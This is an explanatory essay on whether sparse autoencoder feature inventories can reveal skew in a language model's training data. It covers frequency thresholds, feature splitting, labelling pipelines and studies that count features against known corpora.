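# Sparse Feature Inventories as Audits of Training Data Bias

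## What a feature inventory contains and what a data audit must establish

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to make its internal activity readable. For each input, it represents that activity as a handful of features drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as French text, legal citations or the city of Chicago. A feature inventory lists the features in a dictionary that respond to at least some text, with a short label for each and how often it activates. Some labels name countries, religions, nationalities or genders, so an auditor might also be able to learn from an inventory which groups and regions the larger model's training data covered thinly and which it portrayed in a skewed way.

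Evidence that a language model has learned that Nairobi is a city doesn't tell an auditor how many pages of the training data mentioned it. So if an auditor counted 200 features for American cities and 12 for African ones, to use invented figures, it would not follow that the training data contained too little about Africa. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a Google explainer, draws a similar inference about programming. Its map shows 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A large number of them concern programming, which the explainer describes as "likely reflecting the training data distribution". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, makes the more modest claim that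 a good set of features should show that a network "has learned certain properties of the data".

### Activations and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and most neurons don't stand for a single concept. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

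The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each concept gets a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so once the concepts outnumber the dimensions, some directions overlap, and reading one concept picks up traces of others.

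Shi and colleagues work through a very small case, two concepts stored in a single number. Concept A adds 1 to the number when it is present, and concept B subtracts 1. A decoder that takes a positive value to mean A and a negative value to mean B goes wrong only when both concepts occur together, because they then cancel to zero and the input looks empty. If each concept occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the share of each concept's variance that the decoder recovers is

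R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.01 that comes to about 0.99. A linear decoder without the cut at zero cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the concepts are. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are rare and rarely appear together, which is generally true of most place names.

### The sparse autoencoder

To pull the overlapping directions apart, a sparse autoencoder expands the activation into a much longer vector with very few non-zero entries and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In the standard form, an activation x goes through an encoder and a decoder:

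z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the n numbers of x into M numbers, with M much larger than n, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Entry i of z measures how strongly feature i is present. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is that feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the following loss small:

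L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes all activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers hold the decoder columns to unit length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.

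Feature inventories vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, M, beforehand, so it is not an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

Training the sparse autoencoder minimises the average of L over the passages the researcher runs through the model. This matters to an auditor because the text the model itself learned from affects the result only indirectly, through its influence on the vectors x. The autoencoder learns units that reduce error on the supplied passages, so a concept that appears too rarely in them may get no feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists rare concepts among those that ordinary sparse autoencoders struggle to capture.

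### From units to labels

A trained dictionary is not yet an inventory. Many of its units are dead, meaning they respond to nothing. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which roughly 12 million of the 34 million units are live. They add that live units overlap too much for a count of them to be a count of concepts.

The live features also represent real-world subjects less often than the showcase examples suggest. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), many highly active features track punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse, and related ideas often spread over several neighbouring features. This makes feature counts hard to interpret. One dictionary may have a single feature for Nigerian cities, while a larger one has separate features for Lagos, Kano and Ibadan. This feature splitting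 triples the count even though the model and its data are the same.

Labels come from a second language model. The pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published runs as follows:

1. Pass a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens, through the model and the autoencoder, and record where each feature activates.
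2. For each feature, collect 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it activates, and mark the activating tokens.
3. Show the passages to an explainer model and ask for a short description of what they share.
4. Give the description to a scorer model along with fresh passages, some activating and some not, and check whether the description lets it tell them apart.

One of the resulting labels reads, in part, "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", for a feature that fires on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat". Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at about $200 per million features. Scoring the labels can cost much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports $5 for labelling 540 features with GPT-4.1 and $45 for the scoring.

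The choice of passages in step 2 can make a label too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer model is given only the passages with the highest activations, its label is often concise and accurate for those passages but misses much of the rest of the feature's range. Passages drawn evenly from weak to strong activations can produce a label too broad to mean much. A feature that responds to West African cities in general could therefore end up in the inventory as "Lagos" or "place names", even if the labelling model makes no mistake of its own.

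### Three bodies of text

A feature audit involves three collections of text, which need not be similar. The model corpus is the text the audited model was trained on. The dictionary corpus is the text that researchers ran through the trained model to train the autoencoder. The display texts are the passages used to label each feature. The auditor wants to learn about the model corpus, but examines a list of features that was shaped by the dictionary corpus and described using the display texts.

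Often a feature inventory can't be compared directly with the model's training data. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of models such as Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, don't disclose that data. Researchers usually substitute public web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues used RedPajama-v2, a public collection whose mix of sources resembles that of the first Llama's training corpus.

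The danger of mistaking the dictionary's training corpus for the model's is clearest when the two differ greatly. A dictionary trained only on British and Italian place names might well have features for Wales and southern Italy, but it could hardly have any for Africa. That gap would not be evidence about the model's training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) took two Gemma 2 models as Google had released them and trained new dictionaries on about 195,000 medical question-and-answer items. The resulting features included "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis". An auditor who treated that inventory as a description of Gemma's training data would wrongly conclude that Google had trained the models mainly on medical exams.

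Subtler differences in the dictionary corpus may matter too. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, studied location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. They trained one set of dictionaries on 100,000 points spread evenly over the world's land and another on 100,000 points from places that people visit and photograph. Features from the visited places were more closely tied to particular regions. However, the locations and images used to evaluate the features changed along with the corpus, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference each change caused.

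The display texts can distort both the length of an inventory and its contents. In a Gemma 2 dictionary of about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never activated on their RedPajama sample. Only 1 per cent never activated on the Pile, another public collection, which they considered a closer proxy for the training data. Longer passages alone reduced the RedPajama figure to 5 per cent. An auditor who used only the first sample could have wrongly concluded that thousands of working features never activate.

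The classic warning about labelling features from their top examples predates sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, and looked up the sentences that activated it most. In Quora questions, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as a football club's stadium talks or an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The study sampled only 25 neurons, and sparse features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons, so the effect on a modern inventory may well be weaker. A less noticed result from the same study is a bigger problem for labels based on tidy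 examples. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced a recognisable pattern about as often as real neurons did (82 per cent of the time against 80), so coherent top examples are poor evidence that a label has captured anything.

### Skewed relative to what

"Too little about Africa" can mean two things. Count skew means that a group or region appears more or less often in the data than expected from a stated reference. Association skew means that it appears disproportionately with particular roles, topics or judgements, as when a corpus mentions Lagos mostly in stories about fraud. A corpus can have either without the other. If Lagos is underrepresented, doubling the number of stories about fraud there would reduce the count skew but worsen the association skew.

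Count skew has a simple form:

count ratio = (group's share of mentions in the corpus) / (group's share in the reference)

Whether a corpus over-represents or under-represents a country depends on the reference used for comparison. Suppose that Nigeria receives 1 per cent of all mentions of countries in some corpus. Nigeria has nearly 3 per cent of the world's people, so relative to population it is under-represented by a factor of about three. If the reference is instead parity among some 195 countries, each should get about half a per cent, and Nigeria is over-represented by a factor of two. For a corpus in English, the number of English speakers in each country would also be a defensible reference, and would give a third answer. The right choice depends on what the model is for, and an audit must state its reference in order to measure a skew.

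Measuring association skew also requires a reference. An auditor might compare the share of Lagos passages that concern crime with the same share for Chicago, which takes parity between cities as the standard, or compare both shares with recorded crime rates. A count of city features does not show how often each city is associated with crime. The auditor would have to look at which features activate together, or at labels that already combine a place with a judgement.

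Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, write that research has found both the training data and the outputs of language models skewed towards Western and affluent countries. The conclusion in the African case is therefore probably true of many models. This makes it a bad test of the method, because an inventory that reflected only the auditor's choice of web text would probably lead to the same conclusion.

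An audit must also distinguish under-representation in the data from poor representation in the model. The first concerns how often a subject appears in the training documents, and the second concerns what the model can do with that subject. They usually occur together, but not always. A country that appears in millions of drop-down menus for shipping addresses has a high count, but a model learns almost nothing about the country from those menus. A model may represent a small town fairly well if the data includes one thorough encyclopedia article about it.

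### The chain of inference

The influence runs from the model corpus to the model, from the model to the dictionary, from the dictionary to the labels, and from the labels to the auditor, who then has to reason back along the whole chain. How far a gap in the inventory supports a claim about the corpus depends on a ratio:

P(gap | skewed model corpus) / P(gap | balanced model corpus)

If a dictionary trained on American web text would have few features for African cities whichever corpus the model had learned from, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the gap is almost no evidence about the corpus. Finding a large number of features doesn't help, because the count doesn't show what the other corpus would have produced.

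A dictionary leaves out much of what the model has learned, even under favourable conditions. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the dictionary of 34 million units had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The missing boroughs must have appeared in the model's training data, so a topic's absence from the dictionary doesn't show that the data lacked it.

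Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract a concept from the activations, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. All six levels concern the network, so a claim about its training data requires a further inference, even when there is excellent evidence that a feature is real and that the model uses it.

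A track record would justify that step, and a reasonable standard for one has three parts. First, a feature audit should recover a known skew. If someone has counted what is in the model's corpus, or built it with a deliberate imbalance, the inventory should show the imbalance in the right direction and at roughly the right size. Second, the audit should give similar results when repeated. Third, it should find something that methods needing fewer resources miss.

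Sparse autoencoders are hard to reproduce, which is a problem for an audit. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 units, shared 30 per cent of their features when only their random starting weights differed. Cho and colleagues tried to increase the overlap by training autoencoders on text that each model generated from just a start-of-text marker. For the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model, the overlap was 29 per cent with self-generated text and 13 per cent with FLAN, a collection of instructions. Self-generated text had no advantage over ordinary web text, and for Llama 3.1 8B the overlap was around 10 per cent either way. These figures are discouraging but not decisive, because an audit needs stable totals more than stable features. Two dictionaries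 could contain features for mostly different cities and still both include many more American cities than African ones.

Whether features add anything depends on how they compare with three other methods. A corpus audit counts, samples or tags the training data directly, so it requires access to that data. An embedding-association test measures how close the vectors for groups of people are to the vectors for occupations, qualities or other attributes. A behavioural bias audit gives a model prompts that differ only in a demographic or geographic cue, such as a name or a city, and compares its replies.

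## How often a concept must occur to get its own feature

To interpret a missing feature, an auditor must know how rare a subject has to be before a dictionary leaves it out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured this for Claude 3 Sonnet using three dictionaries of different sizes, and found a fairly regular relation between how often a name occurs and whether it has a feature.

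### The completeness study

All three dictionaries came from the same middle layer of the model. The larger ones had a much higher share of dead features, so a dictionary 32 times the size had only about 12 times as many live features.

| Units in dictionary | Dead | Live features | One over live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
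| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and had Claude 3 Sonnet label the five features most active on the last token. A human rater then judged whether any label specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responded to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough. This test is more generous than searching a list of labels because it starts from the concept, though it can still miss features outside the top five.

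The search covered four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings. The frequency estimate came from searching text similar to the dictionary corpus for that name with a space on either side. This crude measure counts the verb "lead" as a metal and misses "Lagos" when a comma follows it. The one-word rule excludes Addis Ababa and Dar es Salaam, and a similar study of countries would have trouble with Chad, Jordan and Turkey, whose names have other meanings.

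Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a feature, and those mentioned rarely or not at all had none. Across the four categories, the chance of having a feature rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve. In each dictionary, this chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by that number, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Cities had roughly the same threshold as the other categories, which is encouraging for a geographic audit.

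Claude 3 Sonnet could list the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but some boroughs had no feature even in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model has many more features than they had extracted. By their rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

The number of live features is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A name that occurs once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 per cent chance of not appearing in such a sample. Some of the roughly 22 million "dead" features could therefore respond to things that are rarely mentioned, including places.

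A bigger problem for an audit is that the dictionary corpus closely resembled Anthropic's pretraining data for the model. A name that was rare in one was presumably rare in the other, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which frequency determines whether a concept gets a feature.

### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple explanation for the pattern. They treat training as a problem of dividing N units among all the concepts in the activations. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ units, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains each time it occurs. If each unit serves one concept and the directions of different concepts don't overlap, training minimises

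Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N.

Suppose every concept is discrete, either absent or present at a fixed strength. When present, a concept adds a loss of 1 if it has no unit and λ if it has one, where λ is the sparsity penalty. A second unit doesn't lower the loss further. The first unit for concept i therefore lowers the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is how often the concept occurs. Only pᵢ varies between concepts, so the best allocation of N units gives one to each of the N most frequent concepts.

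The threshold follows if concept frequencies obey Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues suggested as a possible explanation. Under that law, the nth most common concept occurs 1/n as often as the most common one. If the N most common concepts each have a feature, the rarest of them has frequency p₁/N, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common concept. If that most common concept is present on nearly every token, the cutoff is just below 1/N.

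The cutoff depends on how steeply frequency falls with rank. If frequency is proportional to 1/rankˢ, the cutoff is p₁/Nˢ. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often features fire in three dictionaries and found values of s between 1.00 and 1.20, with a steeper drop among the rarest features. Michaud and colleagues found 0.74 and 0.57 in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Going from 1 million to 12 million live features would lower the cutoff about 20-fold at s = 1.2 but only about 4-fold at s = 0.57. These figures are rough because firing rates imperfectly reflect the frequencies of the underlying concepts, but they are a good reason to check Claude's threshold before applying it to another model.

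Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a related result without requiring that directions never overlap. They assume that activations are sums of a few underlying concepts and that the dictionary allows the right number of active features per input. A dictionary of m units then recovers every concept that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common and C is a constant. This is a much stricter condition than being among the top m. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the theorem guarantees a number of concepts proportional only to the square root of m, and the guarantee weakens as the exponent approaches 1. In the authors' simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem promises.

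Artificial data shows how the simple rule can fail. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts of widely varying frequency and trained dictionaries of 4,096 units on them. Under the rule, each of the 4,096 most common concepts should have got a clean unit. The paper scored each unit as a detector for its nearest concept using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of dictionary averaged about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.97. *SynthSAEBench* attributes part of the problem to the shortage of units, which rewards a dictionary for blending concepts that often occur together. For example, a country mentioned mostly in connection with one war could share a unit with that war.

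### Concepts that take up many units

The rule also assumes that a concept needs only one unit. Years, colours and temperatures vary continuously, and a model's activations for them can lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. A dictionary can cover the manifold with a few broad units or many narrow ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that each unit covered an arc. Adding units kept lowering the loss slightly, and it could take dozens before the gains stopped.

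These small gains matter because a common surface competes with rare concepts for units. If a surface is present on a fraction p of tokens and its loss falls as n^(−β), its nth unit lowers the total loss by roughly pβ/n^(1+β). Suppose a surface is present on one token in ten and β = 0.05, about what Michaud and colleagues measured on spheres of six to eight dimensions. Its thousandth unit still lowers the loss by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The first unit for a country named once in a million tokens can lower the loss by at most 10⁻⁶, so the unit goes to the surface instead. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, the most common concept was a similar surface and all the others were discrete. A dictionary of 100 million units found only 3 million concepts.

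Real dictionaries may not behave this badly. The spheres were hollow, so every point had the same strength. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and when they varied it, adding units stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also found few live units with near-identical neighbours in Gemma Scope, although heavy tiling should have produced many. They leave open which case applies to real models.

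Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a milder version of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Five types of sparse autoencoder spread concepts such as years, days of the week and colours over more features than their geometry required. Some of the features for years responded to the final digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who counted these features would learn more about the concept's shape than about how often the training text mentioned dates.

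Geography may be partly continuous too. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to judge the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous. A linear readout fitted on some of the network's city vectors predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 93 per cent when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22 per cent when they were removed. The task practically requires coordinates, so a language model may not work the same way. To the extent that it does, it could locate a town without a direction specific to that town.

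### Concepts without a unit of their own

Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstructed activations through a combination of other features. Their example is New York City, which a model could specify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Likewise, Kano could lack its own feature and still be represented by features for Nigeria, large cities and the Sahel.

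A model's representation of a rare word may depend on the word's context even before anyone trains a dictionary. Prieto and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder, not a sparse one, to compress records showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it very poorly. In real passages, related words supplied the missing signal, and R² for "Beatles" and the surnames rose above 0.5. A language model might similarly represent a little-known town through the river, province and conflict usually mentioned with it.

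The wording of a test can also determine whether a geographic feature appears to exist. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Using 69,182 city names, they searched for single features that identified the cities in each of 87 countries and six continents. Dictionaries of the two largest sizes recovered these features best, but only because the inputs were questions such as "what continent is [city] in". Without such questions, no dictionary reliably detected the continent. The test also left out countries with fewer than 100 listed cities, so it reveals little about the smallest ones.

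### Feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues compared three dictionaries for the same model. They found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary with 1 million units, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Larger dictionaries also cover subjects that smaller ones lack. A group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

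Even within a single dictionary, the number of features a city gets depends on how its mentions are distributed across its neighbourhoods. Suppose two cities are each mentioned once per 100,000 tokens, always by neighbourhood name. The first city has 20 neighbourhoods, each named at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the second has 1,000, each at 10⁻⁸. With 12 million live features the cutoff is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the first city would probably have 20 neighbourhood features and the second none. An auditor who measured coverage by counting features would wrongly conclude that the training data covered the first city much more than the second.

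Researchers disagree about what it reveals when a feature splits into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting to the training objective, which favours features that can switch off independently. A feature for San Francisco cannot be off while a feature for Alcatraz is on, so the pair is unstable. Shi and colleagues caution that narrower features may reflect real structure in the model or may only improve the training score. In one constructed case, a random dictionary of 1,000 units scored better than the best possible dictionary of two units.

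Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, and think splitting goes away once a dictionary is large enough. Suppose all pets are dogs or cats. A dictionary with one unit for the subject learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat" and loses the general feature. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately. They observed this sequence for words beginning with "a". The general feature detected 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab" in a 512-unit dictionary, 24 per cent at 2,048 units and 95 per cent at 131,072 units. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features per input. They took this as a sign that the cluster of San Francisco features arose because Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong. They haven't tested this on Claude, and their results come only from embedding models. If they are right, a feature for West Africa could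 be present in a small dictionary, missing from a medium one and present again in a large one, with no change in the model.

### Three countries and two dictionaries

The presence or absence of a concept's feature can mislead an auditor even when the frequency rule works perfectly. In an illustrative example, three countries occur at frequencies of 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, and the auditor looks for each in a dictionary with 1 million live features and one with 12 million.

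| Country | Mentions per billion tokens | 1 million live (cutoff 10⁻⁶) | 12 million live (cutoff about 8 × 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | feature | feature |
| B | 200 | no feature | feature |
| C | 10 | no feature | no feature |

The corpus mentions country A fifty times as often as country B. Both countries have a feature in the larger dictionary, so the gap doesn't show there. Only A has one in the smaller dictionary, which exaggerates the gap by making B seem absent from the data. The pattern reverses for B and C, whose mentions differ twentyfold. Neither has a feature in the smaller dictionary, and only B has one in the larger. The table also treats the cutoff as sharp, but the chance of getting a feature actually rises gradually with frequency. B's frequency is only 2.4 times the cutoff for the larger dictionary, so B could well fail to get a feature there.

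Country C has no feature in either dictionary, but it would still have 100,000 mentions in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, and a model could learn a good deal from them.

Real inventories lose the same information. Templeton and colleagues show features for Canada, Belgium, Iceland and Rwanda in their largest dictionary. Under the rule, each name probably occurs more than about once in 12 million tokens, but the features' presence doesn't show how much more often Canada appears than Rwanda. Activation rates would probably differ between the countries, but those rates describe the text the auditor ran through the model, so they can't replace counts from the model's training corpus.

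### Bracketing a frequency

A series of dictionaries of increasing size could in principle recover some of the lost information. If a country has no feature at one size and gains one at the next, its frequency should lie between the two cutoffs. With Anthropic's three sizes, country B would first appear in the largest dictionary, which puts it between about 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, a useful estimate of its true frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Country A already has a feature in the smallest dictionary, so the auditor would know only that its frequency is above 10⁻⁶ and would need much smaller dictionaries to narrow it down. Country C would require about 100 million live features, or a dictionary of nearly 290 million units if 65 per cent were still dead at that size.

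The method assumes that a concept with a feature in one dictionary will keep it in larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the features in their 4,096-unit dictionaries had a close match in every larger one, which only partly supports this assumption. Results near the cutoff would also be noisy, partly because features for rarer concepts tend to recur less reliably across training runs, as *Position* (2025) found in synthetic data. An auditor could reduce the noise by pooling many names, such as 50 cities per country, and comparing the share that have features at each dictionary size. The names would have to be discrete concepts with reasonably clear labels, and the auditor would still have to calibrate the cutoff for each model using concepts of known frequency.

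The most important assumption is that the bracketed frequency is the concept's frequency in the model corpus, not in the data used to train the dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a case where the dictionary's training data seem to have been decisive. A dictionary trained on bird photographs had no unit for purple underparts, which the paper attributes to too few of the photographs showing them. If place names work the same way, training a series of dictionaries would be an inefficient way to estimate frequencies in text that the auditor already has and could search directly. The brackets would be worth computing only if they followed the model corpus when it differed from the dictionary's training data. The Claude study could not test this because its two collections were so alike.

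## Experiments on models whose training text is known

To test whether features follow the model corpus, researchers need a model whose training text they can count. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on novels and used sparse autoencoders to look for the novels' social themes. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted terms in the training data of much larger models, but they measured linear maps, not sparse features. These studies are the nearest available tests against ground truth, though neither varied a group's share of the data to see whether the model's representations changed with it.

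### Features from a shelf of novels

*GPT and Prejudice* exists in two versions. The smaller used seven works by Jane Austen (about 936,000 tokens) and dictionaries of 3,072 units for two of the model's twelve layers. The larger used 37 novels by ten women (7.6 million tokens) and eight sparse autoencoders. Both present the method as a way to find themes and biases in collections too large for people to read.

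Mahran and Simbeck started their search from prompts they had sorted by concept. The smaller version had 318 sentences in 11 groups, such as "female", "male", "marriage", "wealth" and "duty". They kept a feature only if its activation exceeded 5 on 5 to 100 of these sentences, which removed features that were too rare to interpret or too general. They then looked at the ten sentences that activated each remaining feature most. If four or more came from one group, that group became the feature's main label.

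The larger version had 665 prompts, again in 11 groups, and scored selective features in two ways. The firing-rate difference is how often a feature activates on a concept's prompts minus how often it activates on the others. A feature active on 40 per cent of the "female" prompts and 10 per cent of the rest would score 0.30. Average precision, or AP, also accounts for how strongly the feature activates. All the prompts are ranked from strongest activation to weakest. For each prompt in the concept's group, precision is the share of prompts up to and including that one that belong to the group, and AP is the average of these values. If a concept had three prompts and they ranked first, second and sixth, AP would be (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83.

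Mahran and Simbeck assigned 121 features to "female" and 74 to "male". The best detector for "male" had an average precision (AP) of 0.74, but the mean AP was about 0.23. The mean is hard to interpret because a random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the concept's share of the prompts, and the paper does not report how many of the 665 prompts each concept had. If the prompts were split evenly, each concept would have about 60 and chance would be about 0.09, so a mean of 0.23 would be two and a half times chance, a real but weak signal. But a concept with 150 prompts would reach 0.23 by chance. The best "male" detector's result is less likely to be due to chance, which could explain it only if about three-quarters of the prompts were labelled "male".

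The number of features per concept depends on the prompts even more than AP does. If a feature's ten strongest sentences were a random draw from the 318, and "female" had 29 sentences (an even share), the feature would get that label about 0.8 per cent of the time under the smaller version's labelling rule. With 60 "female" sentences, it would get the label about 10 per cent of the time. Doubling the sentences for a concept therefore gives it about twelve times as many accidental features. Many of the features in the study are surely not accidental, but having more sentences would also make a real feature with a loose connection to gender more likely to get the label.

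### What 121 against 74 can mean

Even with perfectly balanced prompts, the two totals would be weak evidence of how often the novels mention women and men. Both genders are common enough in fiction that they should easily pass the one-over-N threshold for getting a feature. Feature splitting alone could explain the difference. Courtship novels written by women might describe their heroines in more varied situations than their male characters, and a dictionary could then split "female" into more features even if "he" and "she" were equally frequent. The eight dictionaries also cover a single model, so pooling their totals can count one pattern several times.

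The results for Austen alone changed with the layer. In the sixth layer, three of the five cleanest features were for "female" and none was for "male". In the twelfth, the cleanest feature was for "male", which also had the most links to other concepts through shared features. If an auditor had examined only one of these layers, either gender could have seemed dominant, depending on the layer.

Mahran and Simbeck did not check the features against word counts, although a program could count "she" and "he" in 7.6 million tokens within seconds. They also did not train a comparison model on other novels, such as ones by men of the same period, or repeat the training with a different random seed. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes representation geometry that varies with the seed while the training data stay fixed, so a single run can't separate the influence of the novels from that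 of the starting weights.

The researchers checked their results only against literary scholarship. For instance, features for marriage and wealth often coincided, and critics have long described marriage in Austen as partly a financial arrangement. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the model learned something about the novels, but much weaker evidence that the method works as an audit, because the researchers knew what they hoped to find and wrote the categories accordingly.

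Social class is prominent in Austen's novels, yet no top-ranked feature represented it. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the model may spread such themes across many features. Later they suggest that the feature is missing because Austen tends to leave class in the background and reveal it through money. Either explanation could be true, but if the method counts as confirmed whether or not a strong class feature appears, the result is not evidence for or against it.

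Mahran and Simbeck reply to concerns about the prompts that an auditor can tune them to the corpus and the question. That makes sense for exploration, where a poor set of prompts only wastes time, but it makes the problem worse for measurement, because the person choosing the prompts also influences the totals. It would be fairer to fix one set of prompts in advance and apply it to models trained on two different corpora. The prompts' imbalance would then affect both models, and the difference between their results would be more informative than either result alone.

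Another limit of the design is that the Austen version trained both the language model and the sparse autoencoders on the same novels. As in the Claude study by Templeton and colleagues, nobody can tell whether a theme has a feature because it was in the language model's training data or the autoencoders'.

### Estimating word counts from linear maps

Merullo and colleagues avoided the need for a dictionary corpus. They studied facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. Earlier work had found that for some relations a single linear map approximates what a model does between reading the subject and producing the object:

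o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the model's vector for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which it predicts the object. The researchers obtained W and b by taking eight examples of a relation, measuring how o responds to small changes in s, and averaging the results. They then tested the map on other examples. Their main measure, causality, is the share of cases in which an edit based on the map changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative. For example, an edit to the vector for Miles Davis should change the model's answer for the instrument he plays from trumpet to guitar.

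The study covered 24 factual relations in three models: OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data, Dolma, is public, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile. For the OLMo models, the researchers rebuilt the training batches and counted how often about 10,000 names and other terms appeared together in the same stretch of text. Searching the roughly 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. An auditor with that much computing power and access to a very large corpus can therefore count the names of interest directly.

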